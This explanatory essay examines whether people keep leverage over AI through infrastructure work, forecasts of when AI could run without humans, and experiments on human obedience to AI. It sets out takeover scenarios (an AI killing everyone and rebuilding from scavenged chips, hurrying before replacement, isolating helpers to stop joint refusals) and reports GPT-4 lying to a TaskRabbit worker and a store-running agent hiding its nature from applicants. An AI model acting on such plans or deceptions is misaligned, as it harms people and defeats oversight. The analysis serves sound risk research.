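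Machines have taken over some of the outdoor work. At a solar site for Hyperion, ten 72-ton robots drive nearly 1,000 steel beams into the ground each day, according to eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*. Robots are much better suited to work on open ground than to wiring. CSIS estimates that wiring takes about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, so one gigawatt would require about 900 electricians working for a year.

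### Where a few people hold up a great deal

The number of people who do a job does not show how easily others could replace them. CSIS quotes official projections of about 81,000 openings for electricians a year in the United States. Employers there are therefore used to replacing electricians, and a company facing a strike could pay more or build elsewhere. But the few hundred people who best understand some part of an ASML machine may be impossible to replace, however much a company offers to pay.

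Data-centre technicians fall somewhere in between. When Uptime Institute asked owners and operators in 2025 which jobs had the highest turnover, 57% named junior and mid-level operations staff. These companies regularly replace individual technicians but could hardly replace a whole shift overnight.

Technicians are probably the best placed to act together. They work in the same building, there may be only a few dozen of them, and they often know what the building is for. But if they refused to work, little might happen for weeks. They could switch off the power in minutes, which is a different and more drastic act.

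Grid controllers are few as well. In March 2020, New York's grid operator asked a few dozen control-room staff to live at its two control centres to avoid catching Covid, because nobody else could run the state's grid. A walkout by such people could stop AI within days, but it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so almost all the harm would fall on others. Most controllers would rightly refuse to cause that harm.

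People could cut off power to data centres selectively. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users of electricity to let the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Van de Graaf notes that Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres in 2022 unless they could generate their own power. This exception weakened the restriction, because developers with enough money could meet the condition.

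Unlike grid controllers, chip engineers could withhold work from AI without shutting down hospitals, but existing chips would keep running for years. They would also need to refuse in large numbers. In July 2024, about 6,500 Samsung workers, by their union's count, went on strike, many of them from the chip business. Samsung said that production was unaffected, and the strikers went back to work within weeks without a deal.

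Governments have organised larger refusals. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China unless they had a licence, and American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese manufacturer of memory chips. The engineers' views hardly mattered, since the rule applied to all of them at once. YMTC kept producing chips and used more Chinese machines.

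## Forecasts of when AI could run without people

Grid controllers, technicians and chip engineers have leverage over AI only while machines cannot do their jobs. Nobody can measure how long that will last, because most of the machines that would replace them do not exist yet. Published forecasts differ by decades, and the reasons they differ are more useful than the dates.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

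People who argue about when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive often mean different things by the phrase. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed a less ambiguous milestone. AIs would count as self-sufficient if, were everyone to die, they could keep copying themselves, starting with the chips, factories, power stations and robots already in place.

To stay switched on without people, AIs would need robots to constantly maintain the power supply and replace worn-out parts. To multiply, they might first make their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips, but the efficiency gains would eventually run out. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build facilities to house and power them. In the long run, they would need new materials as old ones became scarce, and protection from rare disasters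 such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that all this would require science far beyond what people know today.

Cotra's definition depends on what AI is already doing as well as on what it could do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AIs might not build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra doubts that a gap between what AI can do and what it does would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers are keen to automate and face little regulation. Rapid automation seems more likely among chip designers than among data-centre operators, most of whom will not yet let AI control their cooling equipment.

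Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will be within ten. She debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026). Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

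Lee's caution comes from watching simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but most places still have none, probably because of repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but learning to handle the rest took far longer than people expected.

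These are good reasons to distrust a forecast based on demonstrations, but they are weaker if AI becomes a much better engineer than the people who built the delivery robots, as Cotra expects.

### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI controlling them, so better AI could get much more out of existing bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg with just enough force, whereas dancing, which impresses people, is fairly easy for a robot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot on it. Other sensors might make up for this, as lidar makes up for the limits of cameras in self-driving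 cars.

Recent results give each of them some support. The American company Figure tested its robots on chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to the robots. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% when trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, but the result suggests that training alone can make a large difference.

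Tesla's experience is closer to Lee's view. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla has started early production of its Optimus robot but does not expect to deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the hand the main hardware problem because its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear. Tesla also has to fix the robot's AI and make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month.

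In Chinese factories, robots do single jobs at a fixed spot. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes robots that load parts at a wheel-bearing maker. They take 35 to 40 seconds per load, while a skilled worker takes about 15, and they succeed a little over 98% of the time. At 98%, a robot working without a break would fail about once every half hour, so somebody has to be nearby. The same article puts harder car-making jobs, such as welding and assembling wiring, at least eight years away.

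Robots are already faster than people at some tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that one robot cuts threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. But the head of a company that makes sewing robots told Xinhua that the robots still could not run a whole production process without people.

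How long a robot lasts matters as much as how well it works. If factories make ten million robots a year and each lasts ten years, the number in use will eventually reach 100 million. If each lasts a month, it will never exceed about 830,000. Easy repairs would help robots last longer. The Chinese company UBTECH claims that quick-release arms and hands cut repair time by 76% on its latest factory robot, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*.

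### Building enough robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked him whether people should simply extrapolate the growth in production once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but said it is much harder to predict when a robot will become reliable.

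Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. The market research firm Counterpoint puts shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

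Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Few of these robots do work that an AI would need done to run without people. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots used as guides and shop assistants, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

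Forecasts for 2030 also vary. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects manufacturers to ship more than 510,000 humanoids that year, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Forecasters have recently raised their numbers. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley increased its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

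Denain and Rivière consider a scenario that these forecasts do not assume, in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and demand explodes at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main bottleneck would be reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Today's production of reducers, if all of it went to humanoids, would be enough for about 500,000 a year.

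Lee estimates that making 100 million robots would take 10 to 20 years, at 5 to 10 million a year. But if output started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, ten years after Cotra made her forecast. She also thinks millions of robots might be enough for an AI population of reasonable size.

People would have to build the early robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million a year would require about 20 very large factories, 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These workers would have some leverage until robots could replace them, though each country would have reason to fear that a rival's workers would carry on if its own stopped.

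### Tacit knowledge and the last 1%

Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. An AI with excellent robots could have the same problem.

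Cotra replied that companies will probably train AI on this knowledge, because automating chip factories would be profitable. Cotra also said that by then AI may be able to learn the job by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure automation would be profitable, because if machines already do the routine work and people mostly deal with unusual faults, replacing the people would save their salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that chipmakers cannot build factories fast enough, and Collier added that the United States lacks people with the right training to run them.

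TSMC's trouble in Arizona supports both sides. Automation would have been very valuable while a shortage of skilled installers delayed the factory, but the company ended up relying on technicians from Taiwan. Google's system for diagnosing faulty servers incorporates some of its experts' skill, but still needs their help with each new type of machine.

Even apart from tacit knowledge, Lee expects people to keep a small part of almost every job. A robot fixed to a factory floor may do 99% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as somebody puts a box of parts beside it. Companies would use the savings to expand production and hire more people for the remaining 1%. If Lee is right, robots could become far more common without bringing self-sufficient AI much closer.

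However, this is an argument about what companies would find profitable. An AI that wanted to do without people might pay ten times a person's wage to have a robot carry the box. The robots would still have to produce more than it took to maintain them, but they would not have to be cheaper than people. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the machines they use, for example with bigger knobs. His 50 years may therefore be a better forecast of when robots will replace everyone in the economy than of when AI could survive without people.

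### Routes that bypass robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without building millions of humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so physics does not rule out such machines.

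Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to run without people, but thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes are faster than any bird, but nobody knows how to build one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, machines made of steel and plastic may never match a human hand, which heals when it is cut.

This route is the hardest part of the forecast to check, because there is no production line whose output can be counted and little to observe before it works. It would also need the fewest people. A few laboratory workers could stop it by refusing to do the work, but only if they knew what they were growing.

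### How many people an AI would still need

Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has mapped the whole supply chain and counted the people in it. It is also hard to say where the count should stop, since chip engineers need food and the farmers who grow it need tractors.

The number could fall a long way before it reached zero. Planned Obsolescence describes three later stages that apply to any industry. At "adequacy", machines could barely keep producing if all the people left. At "parity", losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only slow a computer down. Cotra thinks AI research could reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would then learn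 physical trades quickly, which is why her timeline for factories is so short.

People might not notice when machines became able to keep production going, even poorly, without human workers, because no company would send its whole staff home to test this.

Cotra and Lee also discussed an AI that relies on people for their bodies but not for their knowledge. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would not put up with it. This arrangement would greatly reduce people's leverage, because almost anyone can follow instructions through an earpiece, which makes them easier to replace than an engineer who is the only person able to repair a machine.

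According to Cotra, the number of people an AI needs matters a great deal for takeover. Once it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people might be enough. A thousand people is one in every eight million alive, and an AI could probably find that many volunteers even if nearly everyone else hated it.

Lee replied that thousands would not be enough, because the work is spread over too many places. If an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone must be at that mine when the robot gets stuck. Someone must also climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. He would not name a figure, but thought the number might be in the millions, or even hundreds of millions.

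His reply is most convincing if the AI's goal is to keep the modern economy running. An AI aiming only to keep a few data centres running could rely on stockpiles for a while and fly its helpers from site to site. It would need far fewer mines, and could choose those nearest its supporters. Scattered workers would also find it harder to organise a joint refusal, so the geography Lee describes does not necessarily give people more leverage.

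### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argued that an AI that killed everyone would be committing a form of murder-suicide, because it would lose its supply of power and chips. He added that robot hands alone would not solve this problem, since most people have hands and still could not run a chip factory. The AI would also need practice, which he expected people to notice.

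However, the AI could wait until robots can do the work. It would not have to practise in secret, because chip companies already want to automate their factories, and people could not tell by looking at an automated factory whether an AI hoped to take it over.

An AI could also kill everyone before it had everything it needed to keep running without people. It could act without a chip factory if it had good reason to think it could build one before the existing chips wore out. Data centres could use the fuel that now supplies homes and industry, although robots would still have to keep some power stations working. The AI would weigh the risk of not building what it needed in time against the risk that people would shut it down or build a rival if it waited.

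In the boldest scenario, everyone is dead and one AI, as clever as the best scientists, is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centres, build more robots from spare parts, and repair each other. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI has time to work out how to make new chips. Its factories could be much simpler than today's. For example, it could fill enormous warehouses with machines that draw circuits using beams of electrons. These machines are too slow for companies competing on cost but far easier to build than ASML's.

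One objection is that the power grid would fail within days or weeks without people. Solar panels that do not rely on the grid would keep working, but many home systems switch off in a power cut, so a robot would have to rewire them.

It is less clear that such a capable AI would fit on one chip. A typical AI server with eight chips uses about 10 kilowatts, while an ordinary solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night. Running the AI on such a server would therefore take about 125 panels, plus batteries. A small solar farm could supply that, but it would be a lot of work for two robots. The robots of 2026 could not do it, since they struggle to make a bed in an unfamiliar house and may not last long without human repair.

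Still, this plan needs much less than a fully automated economy. If robots could repair each other and rewire a solar farm, AI might meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency with thousands of robots instead of millions. The plan would be very risky, because a few early breakdowns could make it fail completely. An AI that expected to survive anyway would do better to wait, but one that expected people to shut it down within a week might take the risk.

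### Handing over the infrastructure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Takeover Not Required* argues that an AI might never have to seize the power grid or the factories, because people will willingly put AI in charge of them. The AI most able to threaten humanity would be the most capable one available, and people would already be using it to run things because it was so capable. The essay has one author and does not claim to speak for the whole institute.

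The essay compares two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team that studies every trade the AI recommends, and the other just makes the trades. If the AI is usually right, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so cautious firms lose out to careless ones.

Speed also creates risks. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But its rivals kept trading automatically, which suggests that firms may learn to avoid one kind of accident without giving control back to people.

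Taking back control would also do more harm each year. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, then adopts an AI and saves 200. Switching the AI off would return the hospital to what was once considered normal, but it would now look like killing 100 patients a week. The essay describes how, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, American officials considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and danger, so people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. MIRI's essay concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a realistic plan, because governments would never agree on the threat in time.

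That is too pessimistic as a general rule. In spring 2020, many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid, at a much greater cost than a two-minute blackout. But many people were already dying by then, and governments still disagreed about what to do. A misaligned AI might give no such warning, and shutting it down could disrupt the hospitals that depended on it.

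### Why takeover could come first

Cotra's five-year timeline would require AI to speed up research enormously and robots to go from loading car parts to running mines by early 2031. That seems possible but unlikely, because the robots of late 2026 can do so little useful work. Lee's estimate of a less than 10% chance within 20 years seems too low. Robot production is growing quickly from a small base, and his argument depends partly on robots having to compete with cheap human labour.

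Lee and Cotra mostly agree about what would change their minds. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots and how well they work, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easily people can repair them. Cotra would also track how much of the work machines have taken over at companies like TSMC. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests watching for AI systems that try to make themselves less dependent on people.

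A long period of dependence on people would not rule out an early AI takeover, because controlling people is much easier than replacing them. Saint-Domingue's planters controlled the enslaved people they depended on to cut their sugar cane. An AI that had taken control of governments and armies could likewise keep technicians and miners at work, and most of them might have no practical way to organize a collective refusal.

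A misaligned AI might also have a reason to hurry, because if its developers plan to replace it next year, it cannot wait 20 years for better robots. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets people to build the robots before it takes over, but an AI already in control could have people build them without hiding their purpose. If it took over in 2030 and needed people until 2050, it could spend those 20 years having them build the robots that would replace them.

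## Experiments on whether people obey and help AI systems

An AI that needed people to build its robots for 20 years would need many of them to keep doing what it asked. Some might refuse just because a machine was asking. Psychologists and economists have begun to test this, mostly by paying people online to take part in short experiments. So far, whether people comply seems to depend on what the machine asks for and whether it explains why.

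Researchers know much more about how people obey each other than about how they obey AI systems. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that, and 26 of the first 40 continued to the highest level. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth went that far. An AI that sends its instructions as text might be a weak authority too. But most of its requests, such as replacing a faulty server, would be far easier to accept than Milgram's.

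### Unethical orders and pointless rules

In four online experiments from 2024, a total of 1,701 people received an unethical order from either a human or an AI supervisor. In the first, 491 of them played a human resources officer whose company had to cut salaries. Each proposed a cut of up to $5,000 for a personal assistant who was a single parent. The supervisor then told them to make the cut $4,151, saying that single parents take more time off.

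The researchers measured how far people moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. On average, someone who had first proposed $1,000 would move to about $1,980 for the human and $1,760 for the AI. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) was 0.24. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

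Making the AI seem more human did not make people obey it more. In the second experiment (443 people), one AI had a robotic voice, while another had a human voice, a human name and, supposedly, emotions. People moved 0.27 of the way for both, compared with 0.37 for a person. In the third (447 people), they moved 0.26 of the way for a human supervisor who supposedly lacked empathy and foresight, about the same as the 0.27 for the AI, and 0.42 for a compassionate and thoughtful one. People may therefore have been resisting any supervisor, human or AI, who did not seem to understand what the order would do to somebody.

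In the fourth experiment, 320 participants thought they were recommending a bonus for a real single parent, and their supervisor told them to make it 8 cents out of a possible dollar. They moved 0.40 of the way towards that amount when the supervisor was a person and 0.29 of the way when it was an AI (d = 0.29). Some may have assumed that a human supervisor had a better reason than the one he gave. The AI had less influence than the person in every experiment, but it still moved people roughly a quarter of the way towards an order that many of them probably thought unfair.

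People showed no such reluctance when an order was merely pointless. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

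Participants were about equally likely to obey the rule whether they read that ChatGPT had chosen it (64.3% obeyed) or that another user of the recruitment website had (63.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.95).

The participants obeyed ChatGPT as often as they obeyed the website's other users, even though they felt less close to it (3.9 compared with 5.7 on an 11-point scale). In similar experiments where the experimenter set the rule, between 51% and 65% of people followed it. So the participants may have obeyed simply because there was a rule, whoever had made it, or because researchers had put it on the screen.

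People may therefore be a little warier of a machine that tells them to hurt somebody, but no warier of one that asks for something harmless. This isn't very reassuring, because most of the work AI needs looks harmless. A technician who replaces a part in a server has no victim to feel sorry for, even if the server is running a misaligned AI. The technician's conscience can help only if they know whom the work serves, which is the third condition for leverage.

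### Asking until somebody agrees

A high refusal rate may not stop an AI that can ask many people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* provides a baseline from experiments in which people instructed other people. The recipients fully obeyed blatantly dishonest instructions only about 25–40% of the time. AI models mostly obeyed such instructions, so a misaligned AI might prefer to use other AI models for any task that doesn't require a body.

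But some of those who refuse might report the AI. Suppose an AI asks people one at a time, and 25% agree, 60% refuse and say nothing, and 15% refuse and report it. The AI will find a helper before anyone reports it about 63% of the time. If it needs ten helpers, it will find all ten before the first report less than 1% of the time.

When a task looks dangerous, people could therefore restrain an AI much more by raising the alarm than by refusing to help. The experimenters counted who complied but gave the people who refused no one to report to, so their results provide little evidence about how close 15% is to the real figure.

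An AI could improve its chances of being obeyed by choosing whom to ask. *When Humans Obey AI* describes a ten-question scale that measures how far people regard AI as a legitimate authority and defer to it, developed in six studies with 972 people. In the last study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a game of dice. Those who scored higher on the scale cheated more. High scorers also tended to think less critically when using AI and to see it as more like a person. No human experimenter gave the same order, so the study did not test whether people obey an AI more or less than they would obey a person.

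### Advice, reasons and moral judgement

People often defer to machines when they are unsure of the facts. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw pictures of targets, marked as allies or enemies, for less than a second each, and decided from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with each decision.

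When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, no better than chance. These people wanted to get the answer right and thought the robot might help. This kind of deference would be most useful to an AI that could keep its helpers unsure about what was going on.

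People seem to want reasons on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The others heard answers that went against common moral norms for 12 of the dilemmas. One group heard them from six people on a video call who pretended to be participants, another from an "AI" that gave only its answer, and another from an "AI" that added a sentence or two of justification. Both AIs were really recordings in a robotic voice, which a member of the research team played.

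The AI that gave no reasons had much less influence than the group of people (d = 0.83). The AI that gave reasons had only slightly less influence than the group (d = 0.22). That smaller difference could be chance (p = 0.60), although an experiment with only about 40 participants per condition could easily miss a moderate difference.

The group and the AIs also seem to have influenced people in different ways. Participants answered aloud and then wrote their answers down privately. Among those who had heard the group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with less than 3% among those who had heard either AI. Many people evidently said what the group wanted to hear. An AI that needed someone to work alone for it would gain little from such agreement, and more from giving reasons that the person still accepted in private.

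One person who had heard the AI give no reasons asked what it was going to do to them, since a crowd might judge them but an AI could not. An AI that controls people's pay has more power over them than this one did.

### Working for an AI manager

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 players spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The manager was another player, a player with advice from an AI, or one of two AI systems.

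Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that used rules devised by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, but Dong and colleagues detected no loss of motivation among its workers, who rated their treatment as equally fair. A harsher AI, which had learned from people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents, about 60% less than the human managers. Its workers felt less fairly treated and lost some motivation. They may have objected to the lower pay, the way the AI judged them, or both.

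Dong and colleagues suggest that people resent a low rating less when it comes from a machine, because they are less likely to take it as a sign of disrespect. Resentment is one cause of strikes, so an AI manager might face fewer of them. However, each worker in the experiment had only one manager and couldn't talk to the others, so nobody could find out that a human manager would have paid more. The job also lasted only about 40 minutes, and workers who compared payslips every month might be much less patient.

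In real workplaces, AI managers may also give people fewer chances to discuss problems with each other. Workers whose accounts appear in *From Tool to Agent (2026)* described AI systems that assigned tasks or recommended what to do. Other people assumed that the system was right, which made it harder for workers to depart from its instructions. Workers also had fewer reasons to talk to the managers and colleagues they had once gone to about problems and exceptions. Such conversations help people discover that others object too, so losing them would make a joint refusal harder to organise, even if nobody intended that.

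### Persuading people

The strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

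The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated conversation. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. In a later experiment, it beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

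AI probably won because it could say more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared. By this time, the debaters had received about eight hours of coaching.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (r = 0.05). If people cannot spot false claims about public policy, they may well miss false claims about whom their work would serve. Knowing they are talking to an AI might not protect them either, since earlier research did not find that labelling messages as AI-written made them less persuasive.

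AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. About half of the opponents still did not change sides after talking to AI. They had also all agreed to take part, whereas people can close an unwanted message from an AI.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A short-lived effect might be enough for an AI that needed a single favour, but an AI that needed a technician's help for years would have to keep persuading them. This might be easy, because an AI manager can talk to its workers every day.

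### From giving money to doing a task

The last experiment tested whether people would act. After a typed conversation, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had talked to an AI, some had talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and some had discussed an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people would give again.

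The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they usually talk to people face to face and here had to type. But the donations were in real money, so AI's advantage was not limited to opinions that cost nothing to express.

A donation is still a poor test of whether people would carry out a task for an AI. Participants could lose at most £1, which the researchers had just given them, and the money went to a famous charity. They also decided within moments. Someone who agrees to collect a package for an AI has hours to change their mind, look up the address or ask a friend whether the request sounds odd. They may also worry about breaking the law.

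AI's advantage also came largely from the size of the gifts. Compared with the canvassers, AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points, but its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. Many tasks can't be partly done. A technician, for example, either opens a door or doesn't. For such tasks, the 6-point difference is probably a better guide to AI's advantage, though it still comes from a request that few people would think dangerous.

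### AI systems that ask for help

In a well-known test from early 2023, before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center examined whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. GPT-4 tried to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle for it.

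The worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website because GPT-4 could not browse the internet, though people often retell this as if the model had arranged everything itself. The test showed that GPT-4 could invent a convincing lie when a conversation called for one, but not that it could find and hire a helper alone. More recent agents need less assistance, as Luna's search for shop staff shows.

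The worker nearly met the third condition, since they suspected the truth and asked about it directly. But they couldn't check the answer and had little reason to try, because the job was small and solving a CAPTCHA for someone with poor eyesight is kind. They might have been more careful if GPT-4 had asked for a key to a building.

Other people refuse. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to give in.

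### Finding out midway

Nearly all the participants in these experiments knew they were in a study, and most were paid volunteers. They could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let them do serious harm, which may have made them more obedient than they would be at work. But workers often have stronger reasons to obey, such as rent to pay and a boss who can fire them. An AI with plenty of money could also offer far more than a £1 bonus. The small stakes in the experiments could make people look more or less willing to help an AI than they are.

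Hardly anyone has tested what people do when they have worked for an AI for some time and then learn that it is harmful. Some would presumably leave at once. Others might carry on because they needed the money, did not believe the news, or feared that they had already broken the law and would have to admit it. An experiment would have to employ people for weeks and convince them that they had helped cause real harm, and an ethics committee would have good reasons to reject it.

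Milgram's work offers some indirect evidence. In versions where volunteers could hear the other man protest, those who stopped did so most often when he first demanded to be let out. Clear evidence of harm can therefore make people refuse partway through a task they had agreed to help with, though many volunteers heard the same demand and continued.

In another version, each volunteer worked beside two people who were secretly part of the experiment. Both refused to go on, one after the other, and only 4 of the 40 volunteers then continued to the highest shock. If people respond to an AI in the same way, one helper's open refusal could lead many others to refuse. An AI could prevent this by messaging each helper privately, so that none of them would see anyone else refuse.

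## AI systems that already hire people

The people in those experiments worked for an AI for less than an hour. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages, people have worked for an AI for months and live on the wages. Since February 2026, the website RentAHuman has also let AI agents, and anyone else, hire strangers for odd jobs. Both cases show how an AI with money to spend recruits people and how much say those people have, though neither involves an AI that is known to be misaligned.

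### How Luna hired its staff

Luna advertised on Indeed, an ordinary job site, and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), and some applicants got an offer after just one. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no experience of shop work, though they were probably the applicants who best understood the AI they would be working for.

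Luna chose not to tell applicants up front that an AI ran the shop. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna immediately said that it was an AI and had no face. Luna was more honest than GPT-4 had been with the TaskRabbit worker, but applicants still had to raise the subject.

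Luna's reason is worrying because it is so ordinary. Luna had two jobs to fill and predicted that some good people would refuse if they learned the truth too early. An AI that is just trying to attract applicants can therefore weaken the third condition for leverage, that people know whom their work serves, even if it has no hidden goal.

Luna also hired tradespeople for short jobs. It found painters through the review site Yelp, though it once picked one based in Afghanistan.

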